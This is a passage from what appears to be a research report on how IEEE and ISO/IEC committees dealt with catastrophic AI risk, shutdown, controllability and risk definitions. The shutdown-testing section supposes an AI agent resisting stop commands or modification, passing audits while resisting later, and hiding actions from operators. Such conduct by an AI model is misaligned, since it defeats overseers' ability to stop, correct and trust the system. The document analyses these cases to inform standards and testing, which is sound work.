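By then the scope had shrunk. In its record of the finished standard, IEEE (2024) kept the first and third parts almost word for word but left out the part about measuring, testing and certifying. The 45-page document may still contain some tests, since a scope statement is only a summary. But the IEEE no longer promised a scale for comparing systems, the promise that would have mattered most to a regulator. One plausible reason is that a single scale would have had to cover very different machines, such as driverless cars, which can fail safely by pulling over, and drones, which fall if they shut down in flight.

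If so, the working group struggled to write a general test even for ordinary breakdowns, and the difficulty of testing for loss of control over an advanced AI would be an extreme case of a problem that standards writers already had.

The hazards P7009's drafters discussed were mostly familiar. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the group, attributed failures to the stresses of the operating environment, to a system's inadequate model of that environment, and to worn components. The second cause resembles distributional shift, one of the problems in the 2016 chapter. The index terms in IEEE (2024), another catalogue record, include hazardous situations, anomalous behaviour, and acceptable, unacceptable and residual risk. These are ordinary safety engineering terms that could apply to a very large harm but don't draw attention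 to that possibility.

Ken Wallace, who chaired the group when it finished, also published a list of the literature it used, which he explained in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. The list has 505 entries, including sources for a planned extension. Systematic reviews make up 72% of the entries and empirical studies 14%. To find material for P7009, the group searched a larger collection with 40 terms, most of them word stems, such as "harm", "fail", "risk" and "ALARP" (a risk "as low as reasonably practicable"). None of the terms refers to catastrophe, AGI or shutdown.

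The search terms probably excluded little, because nearly any paper on AI catastrophe would contain the word "risk". The collection matters more, because Wallace and others had originally built it to inform decisions in industry, and most of what the group took from it was reviews of existing studies. The paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues was theoretical, and there were few experiments on the subject to review. Wallace cautioned that a source's presence on the list did not mean it had influenced the standard, and the group could also search elsewhere. Still, a group that relies on this kind of literature is likely to learn about hazards only after other engineers have studied them many times, as the explanation from standards of evidence predicts.

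### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, gives engineers a process for finding out which values a system affects and building those values into the design, but it does not name particular hazards. IEEE described the aim as considering ethics at each stage of development to help avoid unintended negative consequences.

The project team first describes the planned system, the setting in which people will use it, and everyone it might affect, including people who never use it. The team then uses several ethical theories to identify the values at stake, and ranks those values. It rewrites the important ones as "ethical value requirements" and derives from these the technical and organisational requirements that engineers can work to. It also assesses the risks to each value, chooses controls, and keeps records so that others can follow the reasoning.

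These steps could cover a harm to all of society. Suppose a company is designing an AI tool for biologists. The team lists the general public among those affected and identifies protection from disease as a value. It then derives an ethical value requirement that the tool must not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The engineers turn that into system requirements, such as checks on who can use the tool and a set of hazardous requests that the tool must be shown to refuse before it is released.

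But nothing guarantees the team will think of pathogens. If it consults only hospitals and patients, it may follow the process just as faithfully and end up with requirements on privacy and accuracy instead. The team could also consider the risk too unlikely and drop it at the ranking stage. The outcome depends heavily on whom the team consults, which favours the participation explanation, although the people who matter here are those involved in each company's project, not those who wrote the standard.

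### Turning the shutdown advice into a requirement

The AGI committee advised that systems should accept shutdown and modification, but turning that advice into a requirement would take a lot of work. A first draft of a clause might read, "When an authorised operator issues a stop command, the system shall halt within five seconds and shall take no action to delay or prevent the halt." An auditor could not use this clause without a definition of the system, a test and a pass threshold.

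Defining the system is difficult because an AI agent may consist of a trained model, the software around it, the tools it can use and any other programs it has started. The clause would have to specify whether the system has stopped if the model halts but a program it launched on a rented server keeps running. It would also have to define an authorised operator, since a system that anyone can stop is easy to sabotage.

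For the test, an auditor could give the agent a long series of tasks and interrupt it at random moments. Some tasks should reward the agent for finishing, so that it loses reward by stopping, and some should give it a way to interfere, such as access to the file that carries out the stop command. To test modification, the auditor could change the agent's instructions halfway through and check whether it keeps working towards the old ones or tries to undo the change. Nobody could have run this test on a highly capable system in 2016, but auditors could at least have tried it on later AI agents.

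Suppose the agent stops properly in all of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials would support a claim that the agent resists less than once in a thousand stops, and a claim of less than once in a million would need about three million. A company might accept the lower standard for an agent that books flights, but it would be very weak for a system that could do irreversible damage by refusing once.

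A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the trials resemble real use. A sufficiently capable system might recognise a test, stop every time during the audit, and resist later when resisting would work. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this. The AGI committee also wanted systems to have no incentive to resist, which no standard test could establish.

A committee could have avoided much of the difficulty by requiring a mechanism instead of a disposition, such as a way for operators to cut a system's power without going through any software the system controls. An inspector can verify that by looking at the wiring and trying the switch. Engineers in some industries already work this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for inspecting nuclear plants whose safety system has to be physically separate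 from its control system. The AGI committee would have accepted an independent power switch only as a backup.

P7009 is much closer to the switch than to the committee's goal. Its proposers wanted dependable ways to end an operation after a malfunction, and they first planned a weak-to-strong scale that might have supplied a threshold. But a system that resists shutdown because shutdown would lower its score is doing what its objective rewards, which isn't a malfunction in the usual sense. An engineer could classify the resistance as anomalous behaviour and apply the standard to it, but the drafters described only machines that break or misread their surroundings, not machines with a reason to keep running.

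### Later projects

In November 2024 the IEEE authorised the P7009 group's second project, P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. It covers how to intervene when a system in operation starts to behave anomalously. This is closer to the concern about losing control, because it deals with what happens when people try to take over. Wallace's search terms for the project include "near miss", "domino" and "root cause analysis", so the group was again starting from the study of industrial accidents.

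In September 2024 the IEEE authorised another project, P2817, the *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*. It is meant to help engineers put together their own process for checking a system and to document challenges and good practice, but as a guide it will set no requirements.

In a June 2026 report on a workshop held two years earlier, Farrell and colleagues, among the engineers closest to this work, judged existing standards poorly suited to adaptive, learning systems in open environments. They called IEEE 7009 initial guidance and named P7009.1 as one of several initiatives to come. They expected shared terminology and benchmarks within ten years, but thought broad acceptance by regulators would take more than twenty. The society-wide concerns they listed included the energy that large language models consume, mass unemployment, poverty and unrest, but not loss of control over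 advanced AI or its use to cause mass deaths.

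## The founding of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, 2017 to 2018

In October 2017, while IEEE volunteers were drafting the P7000 standards, ISO and IEC created a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Their joint committee on computing, JTC 1, established it by a unanimous vote for Resolution 12 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia. Eighteen national bodies approved the resolution, including those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. An ISO/IEC standard on catastrophic AI risk would most naturally have started in SC 42, so the scope its founders set for it matters.

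### Resolution 12

IEC (2017) sent its management board the resolution to vote on, along with the form that justified it. SC 42's scope begins "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". The committee leads JTC 1's programme on AI and guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. A committee on medical devices, for example, could take its AI terms and methods from SC 42 instead of inventing them.

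JTC 1 appointed Wael Diab of the United States as chair, and the American national body took on the secretariat. China offered to host the first meeting and expressed interest in a vice-chair's post.

JTC 1 recommended that SC 42 cover four topics: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. Foundational standards are mainly about terms and concepts. Trustworthiness covers qualities such as reliability, safety, security and transparency. Neither the resolution nor the form defines "societal concerns". The form added a fifth item, the existing big data work of a JTC 1 group called WG 9.

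Lisa Rajchel, JTC 1's secretary, signed the form, which gives mostly commercial and regulatory reasons for acting in 2017. JTC 1 had been publishing AI vocabulary since 1995, but companies were now selling many more products that used AI effectively, and governments had begun to take an interest. With new regulation possible, Rajchel wrote, "now is the time to address AI standardization". She wrote that the new standards would help people communicate about AI and accept the approaches behind its future development, and would "address the interests and concerns of governments and society".

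That last purpose could have included catastrophic risk if a government or anyone else had raised it, but the form's only example of an application was autonomous vehicles.

The form also asked for a survey of similar work elsewhere. Rajchel answered that, to the best of JTC 1's knowledge, "nothing is being developed that would overlap". But the IEEE had approved the first three P7000 projects by the end of 2016. JTC 1 evidently knew that the IEEE was active in the field, because the form lists it first among the organisations SC 42 should work with. Perhaps nobody had looked closely. The form relied on a preliminary study by a JTC 1 group on emerging technology, which had covered national strategies, industry collaborations and open-source projects. Rajchel may instead have regarded the IEEE's projects as ethics and SC 42's as technology, but that explanation is less simple and hard to reconcile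 with a programme that included trustworthiness and societal concerns.

A closer look at the IEEE's work would have revealed Ethically Aligned Design, which has a chapter on superintelligence. The planned partnership with the IEEE seems to have been slow to form. In September 2020, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* listed eight approved outside liaisons, including the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD and the Partnership on AI, but not the IEEE. Individual IEEE members could still take part through their national bodies.

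### The ISO board's condition

Under a rule adopted earlier in 2017, the management boards of both ISO and IEC had to ratify the scope of any new JTC 1 subcommittee. The IEC's board ratified SC 42 as proposed, but ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees ISO's committees, agreed to create it only if JTC 1 removed societal concerns and the big data work from the initial programme of work. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2017* (2017) records this decision, dated 22 November 2017, as Resolution 125.

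The resolution attributes the objection to "some TMB members" (TMB is the board's abbreviation) without naming them or giving their reasons. The board voted by correspondence, so there are no meeting minutes that might explain the objection.

The objection is rather odd given who sat on the board. In February 2017 the board had set up a task force of ten of its own members, from the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Germany, China, Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa, Japan and South Korea. All ten countries approved Resolution 12 that October. Unless every objector held one of the board's other seats, at least one national body objected in November to a programme its own delegates had accepted the month before. This can easily happen, because a national body may send a computing specialist to JTC 1 and a senior manager to the board.

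One possible motive was a dislike of ISO standards on social questions. In the autumn of 2017, six business organisations, including the International Organisation of Employers, urged ISO's members to vote against a new committee on social responsibility. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Joint letter from 6 business organizations* (2017), they expected it to conflict with existing authoritative standards and confuse companies. Some of the same national bodies were therefore hearing these objections within weeks of the vote on SC 42. But no direct evidence connects the two, and the board was not hostile to social subjects in general, since it created a committee on ageing societies eight days after it set the condition on SC 42.

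The board may instead have wanted to avoid duplication. This would explain the exclusion of big data, since WG 9 was already working on it. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2018* (2018) records a similar case from February of that year, when the board told its new committee on privacy in consumer products to work with JTC 1's security subcommittee to avoid overlap. Duplication is a less obvious explanation for the exclusion of societal concerns, though board members could have thought that ISO's existing guidance on social responsibility already covered part of the subject.

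Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the term "societal concerns" was too vague. A committee with that term in its programme could have claimed almost any subject, from unemployment to autonomous weapons, and a cautious board member might have wanted to know what it meant before agreeing. This would also explain how the dispute ended.

### Beijing and the partial approval

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, while its programme was still in dispute. The delegates passed one resolution to include societal concerns and another to take over the big data work. JTC 1 ratified both and sent them to the two boards. On 7 May, after consulting the secretary of ISO's board, JTC 1's secretary moved the big data projects to SC 42, and JTC 1 disbanded WG 9.

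ISO's board partly gave way on 28 May. In Resolution 53/2018, it approved the inclusion of "certain aspects of 'societal concerns'" but did not list them. The IEC replied that it had nothing further to do because its original approval had already included the topic.

The committee's own accounts of these events omit that ISO's board at first made the exclusion of societal concerns a condition of the committee's existence. In the 2020 business plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 described the Beijing resolutions as a response to "comments" from the ISO board's review. It reported that the board had approved the inclusion of societal concerns but did not mention the restriction to certain aspects. The committee's official page (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) also referred to comments.

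The dispute is useful but limited evidence for the mandate explanation. It shows that people above a committee could remove a subject from its programme without giving a public reason, even after a unanimous vote to include it. However, the exclusion lasted only about six months, during which SC 42 met once, and it applied only to the initial programme of work, not to the scope. Neither board resolution mentions catastrophe, superintelligence or speculative risks. The approval in May could have covered catastrophic risk or left it out, depending on which aspects the board had in mind.

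### The working groups

In Beijing, the delegates created one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups, which investigate a subject and suggest projects. The study groups covered computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases and applications. Of the four topics JTC 1 had recommended, only societal concerns had no group at the start.

SC 42 replaced its study groups with working groups at the next two meetings, in California in October 2018 and Dublin in April 2019. It also set up a joint group with SC 40, JTC 1's subcommittee on IT governance. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the early structure was as follows.

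| Group | Subject | Formed | First convenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | April 2018 | Paul Cotton, Canada |
| WG 2 | Big data (from 2020, all data for AI and analytics) | October 2018 | Wo Chang, United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | October 2018 | David Filip, Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | October 2018 | Fumihiro Maruyama, Japan |
| JWG 1 | Governance implications of AI, with SC 40 | November 2018 | Janna Lingenfelder, Germany |
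| WG 5 | Computational approaches | April 2019 | Tangli Liu, China |

SC 42 understandably had no group on societal concerns in April 2018, when ISO's board had not yet allowed the topic, but it did not create one after the board approved the topic either. Big data, the other subject the board had tried to exclude, got its own working group within five months.

Diab reported in 2020 that SC 42 considered ethics and societal concerns "across the entire work program" and had started one project specifically on them, an overview. The trustworthiness group was responsible for this overview and for projects on bias, risk management, functional safety and the robustness of neural networks. The overview was one of the committee's 21 active projects, although some of the others, such as the one on bias, also dealt with harm to society.

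There is a reasonable case for spreading a subject in this way, because engineers who ignore a separate group's ethics document may still see a requirement in the risk management standard. The drawback is that no convenor has to report on the whole subject or look for what is missing. The IEEE had given that task to its committee on AGI and superintelligence in 2016, which produced a chapter. SC 42 had no equivalent group, so anyone raising an unusual concern about society would have had to compete for attention in a working group that already had several technical projects under way.

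### Excluded, or just not named?

On its form for new subcommittees, ISO asks for a scope that defines the limits of the field "precisely", but SC 42's scope sets hardly any limits within AI. It doesn't restrict the committee to systems already on the market, to a particular level of capability or to harms below a certain size.

ISO can exclude a subject from a committee's scope. In March 2018, between the two decisions on SC 42, ISO's board approved a revised scope for its committee on water reuse. That scope excludes the limits on acceptable water quality, on the grounds that governments, the World Health Organization and other competent bodies should decide them. ISO could have written a similar clause for AI, leaving threats to national or global security to governments, but it did not. SC 42's scope therefore permitted work on catastrophic risk without mentioning it.

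SC 42 could also have worked on much of the problem without using the disputed term. In Beijing the delegates asked the study group on trustworthiness to study ways to establish trust in AI systems through transparency, verifiability, explainability and "controllability". They also asked it to examine engineering pitfalls, typical threats and risks, and ways to make systems safe, secure and robust. Corrigibility, which the IEEE's AGI committee had wanted every team to ensure, is a form of controllability. An expert worried about losing control of an advanced system could have raised this with the group as an engineering problem, even while the ISO board's condition was in force, because the board had not objected to trustworthiness.

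Other parts of catastrophic risk would have fitted less neatly. A project to keep AI systems from helping people build weapons could have counted as security, but a national body might have called it a societal concern or a matter for governments. Mass unemployment or a breakdown of public order would almost certainly have counted as societal concerns, so whether the committee could work on them would have depended on which aspects of such concerns the board had approved.

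SC 42's later work confirms that its scope covered control. Its 2020 business plan lists methods for designing and assessing the controllability of autonomous systems among possible new activities. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that in 2021 the committee agreed to hold a ballot on a project about the controllability of automated AI systems. The committee's scope had not changed in the meantime.

No rule in SC 42's founding documents excluded catastrophic risk, so the strictest form of the mandate explanation fails for this committee. A looser version is more convincing, because the committee's leaders understood their job as helping a growing industry and the committees that served it. In the market requirements section of the 2020 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 gave examples from healthcare, manufacturing and finance, cited a forecast that spending on AI would reach $52.2 billion in 2021, and concluded from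 this that AI was "ripe for standardization". The committee could still have discussed a disaster caused by a future system, but with these priorities its leaders had little reason to raise the subject themselves.

There is no sign that anyone else proposed work on catastrophic risk. It does not appear in Resolution 12, the founding form, the two decisions of ISO's board or the instructions to the three study groups. The ISO/IEC committee's eight outside liaisons in 2020 included the Partnership on AI, which the IEEE's AGI committee had mentioned in its chapter, but none of the organisations to which the AGI committee's members belonged, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

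This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because national bodies' contributions to the meetings in Vladivostok and Beijing circulated as internal papers. Even the board's objectors in November 2017 stayed anonymous, though their objection changed the outcome. A delegate could have raised catastrophic risk at either meeting, found no support and left no public record.

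## What the SC 42 documents say about risk, 2018 to 2024

SC 42 had published 32 documents by September 2024, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). Many cover narrow subjects, such as data quality or the hardware that runs machine learning. Catastrophic risk would most naturally have come up in the seven that deal with AI in general or with the harm it can do.

| Document | Published | Type | Subject |
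|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | May 2020 | Technical report | Trustworthiness |
| 22989 | July 2022 | Standard | Terms and concepts |
| TR 24368 | August 2022 | Technical report | Ethical and societal concerns |
| 23894 | February 2023 | Standard containing guidance | Risk management |
| 42001 | December 2023 | Management system standard | How an organisation runs its AI work |
| TR 5469 | January 2024 | Technical report | Functional safety |
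| TS 8200 | April 2024 | Technical specification | Controllability |

Of the seven documents, auditors certify companies only against 42001. None is about catastrophe, but together they cover several ideas that arguments about catastrophe depend on, including general AI, misuse, human control and harm to society.

### AGI as a dictionary entry

SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines AGI as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". According to a note, people often use the term to mean something stronger, a system that can do every task a human can. The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which works on defined tasks to solve a specific problem.

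ISO/IEC 22989 defines AGI, which counts against the idea that SC 42 considered the subject out of bounds. The IEEE had written of "alleged" AGI in 2017, but 22989 uses the term without that qualifier. It does not link AGI to any danger, however, and its main definition sets a low enough bar that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months after the standard came out, arguably meets it. The standard defines 35 terms under the heading of AI, and superintelligence is not among them.

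Their definition of autonomy comes closer to the worry about losing control. The 2020 report on trustworthiness defined an autonomous system as one that follows its own rules as a result of learning. In 22989, it became one that can change its intended use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. This later definition excludes a driverless taxi that can't give itself a new purpose but includes a system that rewrites its own goals unsupervised, which is roughly what the IEEE's AGI committee had warned about in 2016.

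The definition of an AI system fits poorly with this one. It covers engineered systems that produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read strictly, it might exclude a system that had replaced those objectives with others. A more sensible reading would still include that system, since people built it to pursue their objectives and it failed to. The drafters did not discuss the problem in either definition.

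ISO/IEC 22989 also states in its introduction that words such as "understanding" and "decisions" are not meant to anthropomorphise AI, and that some systems can "rudimentarily simulate" such characteristics. Still, it gave other committees an agreed term for AGI and a definition of autonomy that includes a system changing its own goal. After July 2022, anyone proposing a clause on either subject could have started from these definitions.

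### What counts as harm, and as misuse

The report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, came out of the instructions that SC 42 gave its study group in Beijing in 2018. The Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety.

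The definition sets no upper limit on harm, so it covers an engineered pandemic as well as a burnt hand. It would cover the collapse of a government only if someone were hurt. The section on safety goes further and includes "intangible harm", for example to social and cultural environments. The document also counts human society at large as a stakeholder in an AI system, and mentions a view from business theory that treats the natural environment as a stand-in for future generations.

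The examples in the SC 42 documents are much smaller in scale than the definitions. One compares a driverless car with a robot vacuum cleaner to show that danger depends on the application and not on autonomy alone. The examples of how attackers can use AI are guessing passwords and breaking into accounts. Other passages warn that bad actors could use systems that imitate handwriting, voices or conversation to deceive people, and describe chatbots that posed as members of a dating service.

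Most of the security section is about attacks on AI systems. An attacker might corrupt the training data, alter a traffic sign slightly so that a car misreads it, or copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. This focus was reasonable in 2020, when these attacks had a large research literature and no public AI system could do much to help somebody design a pathogen. The explanation from standards of evidence would also predict it.

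The report uses "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation, as when a driver stops watching the road. This is one of its four categories for problems between people and automation, which match those that the researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced in a 1997 paper on human factors. "Use" means that automation helps people reach their goals, "disuse" means relying on it too little, and "abuse" means designing a system without enough respect for its users, for instance by making it hard to override. None of the four obviously covers people who use AI to cause harm deliberately, such as a terrorist using a chatbot.

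The Bureau of Indian Standards text also includes Guide 51's broader phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers any use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It is predictable that someone will ask a capable chatbot for help with a weapon, so the phrase could support a requirement about such requests. But the drafters used it only to describe what safety work should consider.

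These choices suggest that the drafters drew on studies of people who operate automated machinery, which is where Parasuraman and Riley's categories came from. Those categories suit a committee concerned with cars and medical devices. People who worried about weapons would probably have wanted "misuse" to mean something else. This gives the participation explanation some support, but not much, because the committee wrote separately about malicious use and could have expanded that passage without changing any terms.

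SC 42 returned to the subject two years later in ISO/IEC TR 24368, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022). The report describes a growing risk of harm in six areas: finances, psychology, physical health or safety, intangible property, social or political systems, and civil liberties. For political systems, it gives the examples of election interference and loss of trust in authorities. It also lists autonomous weapons as something that could affect the right to life.

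They kept the idea of misuse as over-reliance but changed the meaning of abuse to include repurposing a system for an area it was not designed or tested for. Using a drug discovery tool to design poisons would fit that description well. One of their examples of good practice was for an organisation to decide in advance which applications it will not pursue.

The ISO/IEC drafters warned that, if developers ignore ethical and societal concerns, a technology can have serious social consequences "even if it performs flawlessly from a technical perspective". The IEEE's AGI committee had made a similar argument about a system that maximises a badly chosen objective. However, the ethics report describes a future in which existing AI systems gradually spread into new fields and become more automated, and none suddenly becomes much more capable than the people supervising it.

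The drafters explained utilitarianism with two hypothetical cases, the trolley problem and a hospital that dissects a healthy person to supply organs to several patients. A technical report can therefore include hypothetical examples, and a paragraph on superintelligence would have been no more speculative than these. That makes it harder to believe that standards of evidence alone kept the subject out.

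The ISO/IEC report groups its principles into 14 themes, mostly taken from a study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that compared 36 sets of AI principles. One of those sets, the Asilomar principles published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, calls for planning and mitigation efforts against "catastrophic or existential risks". The report's themes include safety and security, and human control of technology. But ISO's own summary of the report highlights bias, lack of transparency, privacy violations and diminishing human autonomy.

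### Taking back control

TR 24028 describes controllability as a reliable way for an operator to take over from an AI system. An operator who can do this at any time has a good defence against losing control of the system. The document says a developer should first settle who gets what control over whose system. It lists as candidates the service provider, the vendor, the supplier of an AI component, the user and "an actor with regulatory authority". Including the last is bold, since it means a regulator might be able to take over a company's AI system, but the document does not develop the idea.

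The detailed advice was about keeping people involved. Decision-makers should have the final say where AI only supports them, and subject experts should be able to check results and send back corrections. Another section recommended a further backup, like the independent power switch, in the form of a separate safety function that monitors the AI's decisions and puts the system into a defined state when it detects a problem.

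The drafters recognised two of the difficulties that had troubled the AGI committee. Systems that keep learning after release can change how they make decisions, which makes them less predictable. Mistakes in a product's specification are difficult or impossible to correct later, and the committee had given a similar reason for thinking about safety from the start.

The SC 42 drafters called "a complete and correct specification" essential for complex tasks in varied environments. Much of the research behind the IEEE chapter, however, was based on the suspicion that nobody can write such a specification, and aimed to develop systems that stay safe when the specification is wrong.

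The drafters described hardware components that "act maliciously", putting the phrase in quotation marks. Stray radiation can flip a memory cell and cause a unit to produce plausible but wrong answers.

TS 8200, published in 2024, goes much further on controllability. It grew out of the project that SC 42 agreed to put to a ballot in 2021. The specification sets out a framework for observing an automated system's state, transferring control of the system, estimating the cost of the transfer, handling uncertainty during the transfer, and checking that all of this works.

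These steps matter because a handover can fail in several ways. An employee who stops an AI agent halfway through paying 500 invoices needs to know which payments have gone out, which are in progress and whether the agent has started any other programs. If the agent's records are wrong, the company may pay some suppliers twice. If the employee takes ten minutes to work out what happened, the accounts need protection in the meantime. Anyone trying to regain control of a far more powerful system would face the same problems, so solving them in advance is useful.

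The framework does not address a system's motives. The vocabulary standard describes controllability as letting a person or another outside agent intervene in how a system works, and the scope of TS 8200 covers how to do so. Corrigibility also requires that the system have no reason to interfere with the intervention. An engineer could follow the framework carefully without ever asking whether the agent would score higher by hiding a payment.

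Standards of evidence may explain why the specification covers only the part that engineers can test, but they explain the timing less well. Engineers could test handovers between people and machines long before 2016, so no new test explains why SC 42 took up the subject when it did.

TR 5469 deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A typical example is a guard that stops a press when someone reaches into it. The report covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

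ISO/IEC TR 5469, "Functional safety and AI systems" (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can still identify the properties they need and ways to achieve them. For Class III, they can't do that. A model whose makers can't predict what it will do in a new situation would probably belong in Class III.

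At the strictest level of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, a system in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the same arithmetic as for shutdown trials, showing this from testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore rely heavily on evidence about how they designed the system, and for a large neural network much of that evidence doesn't exist.

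The natural response to a Class III system is to keep it out of safety functions and put a conventional safeguard around it. This works for a robot arm, which a simple circuit can stop. It helps less with a model that gives a user instructions for making a pathogen, because the harm comes from information rather than from a machine that can be switched off.

### Risk to whom?

The documents draw on two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and people usually describe risk in terms of its sources, possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An analyst has to know whose objectives are at stake to apply the first definition, and who could get hurt to apply the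 second.

SC 42's vocabulary standard, trustworthiness report and risk management guidance use the ISO 31000 definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", the wording in ISO's common text for management systems. The functional safety report uses the Guide 51 definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

TR 24028 takes its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from Guide 51, but its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Taken literally, this means an AI system is safe if uncertainty has no intolerable effect on objectives. The definitions don't specify whose objectives count or mention anyone who could be harmed. The committee almost certainly did not intend this, since it wrote elsewhere that risk depends on how likely an event is and how badly it could affect stakeholders,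 including society.

Suppose, for example, that a company's AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The company is worth $10 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. If it considers only its own finances, it will count 1% of the expected harm.

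More generally, if *p* is the probability, *H* the harm to others and *L* the most the company can lose, the expected harm is *pH*, but the company counts at most *p* × min(*H*, *L*). Once the harm exceeds what the company can lose, further harm doesn't change its calculation, so it would still count $10 million if the harm were $10 trillion.

A safeguard that costs a company $50 million and halves the chance of disaster might prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the company's own expected loss by only $5 million. A company that minimises its own losses would not buy it. Economists who study law call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for catastrophes, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

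The example is deliberately extreme. Real managers care about their reputations, and a large enough disaster would also harm them and their families. A company can also adopt broader objectives. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an organisation's main objectives are expected to include fairness and safety as well as reputation. If a company's objective is that its products should not kill anyone, the ISO 31000 definition covers every death, but the weakness of the definition is that the company chooses its objectives.

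Under the Guide 51 definition, someone still has to estimate the 0.1% likelihood, and there are no past cases to count for an event that has never happened. Guide 51 also calls for risk to be tolerable, and people disagree strongly about how much risk of a global disaster is tolerable. Both definitions require a judgement about likelihood, but they differ in whether $1 trillion or $10 billion goes into the calculation.

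SC 42's TR 24028 calls risk management "especially suited to new technologies where the unknown is greater than the known" and adds that it helps in areas where no recognised measurements exist yet. That would have been a good argument for including catastrophic risk despite the lack of data. This passage weakens the explanation that standards of evidence kept catastrophic risk out, at least for guidance on risk.

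### How far the standards ask about society

ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider effects on the business, on individuals and on society separately when they assess consequences. This is broader than the ethics report's description of it as guidance on "AI-related risks faced by organizations", which sounds as if only the organisation's own losses matter. In the example, the $1 trillion would appear under society even though the company could never pay it. Because this is advice, a company that ignores it breaks no requirement.

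The management system standard, 42001, is stricter. To comply, an organisation has to analyse what its AI risks could mean for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It also has to set up a process to assess how its AI systems affect people and society, document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. An annex lists suggested effects to consider, including those on jobs, health and national security, and the use of misinformation for political gain. A company that had identified the $1 trillion scenario would have to consider it in its risk assessment to comply.

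Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a law, a customer or a contract requires it. A company that adopts it decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it explains why, but responsible managers must approve whatever risk remains.

So the company in the example could find the 0.1% chance, write it down, have a manager accept it and still receive a certificate. An auditor might question the criteria, but 42001 sets no level of harm that is too high to accept. A company could also fail to think of the scenario, as could a team following IEEE 7000.

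The paperwork could still have some effect. A signed document accepting a one in a thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would look terrible in court, and many managers would refuse to sign it. Insurers and investors might also ask to see it. But the paperwork can have these effects only if someone inside the company raises the scenario, which is one reason European officials later objected to relying on standards built around an organisation's own objectives.

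None of this required SC 42 to take a position on catastrophic AI risk. Under a standard that covers effects on "societies", a company can consider mass deaths, a rise in unemployment or a loss of local culture, and all of them count as the same kind of entry. This is sensible for most users, since a firm that sells scheduling software has little reason to worry about mass deaths, but a developer of frontier AI follows the same text.

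### Plans for 2025 and after

In May 2025 SC 42 added detail on assessing effects on society by publishing 42005, which guides organisations through an impact assessment of an AI system and its foreseeable applications. ISO/IEC JTC 1 says the aim is to understand how a system may affect "individuals, groups, or society at large". The phrase "foreseeable applications" is useful to anyone worried about weapons, because it covers what users might do with a system as well as what the company sells it for. But 42005 is guidance, so it makes a good assessment easier to do but doesn't require one.

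In July 2025 the committee published 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies against 42001. It requires auditors to have specialised knowledge of AI. Better-trained auditors are more likely to notice when an assessment omits an obvious danger, but 42001 still sets no limit on acceptable harm.

The committee also published a technical report on beneficial AI systems in September 2025. It describes eight kinds of benefit: functional, economic, environmental, social, societal, cultural, intellectual and personal. SC 42 has published no similar report on the largest harms AI could cause. In the business plan it circulated that month, it said AI can "turn what used to be science fiction to science faction" and cited a forecast that spending on AI would reach $632 billion by 2028.

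Some of the newer projects could bring parts of catastrophic risk into the committee's work. SC 42 started 17 projects in the year to September 2025, on subjects including AI incident reporting, risks in generative AI and resilience assessment. The incident project may matter most in the long run. If companies report near misses in a common format, later committees will have the kind of record engineers in other industries use to write requirements.

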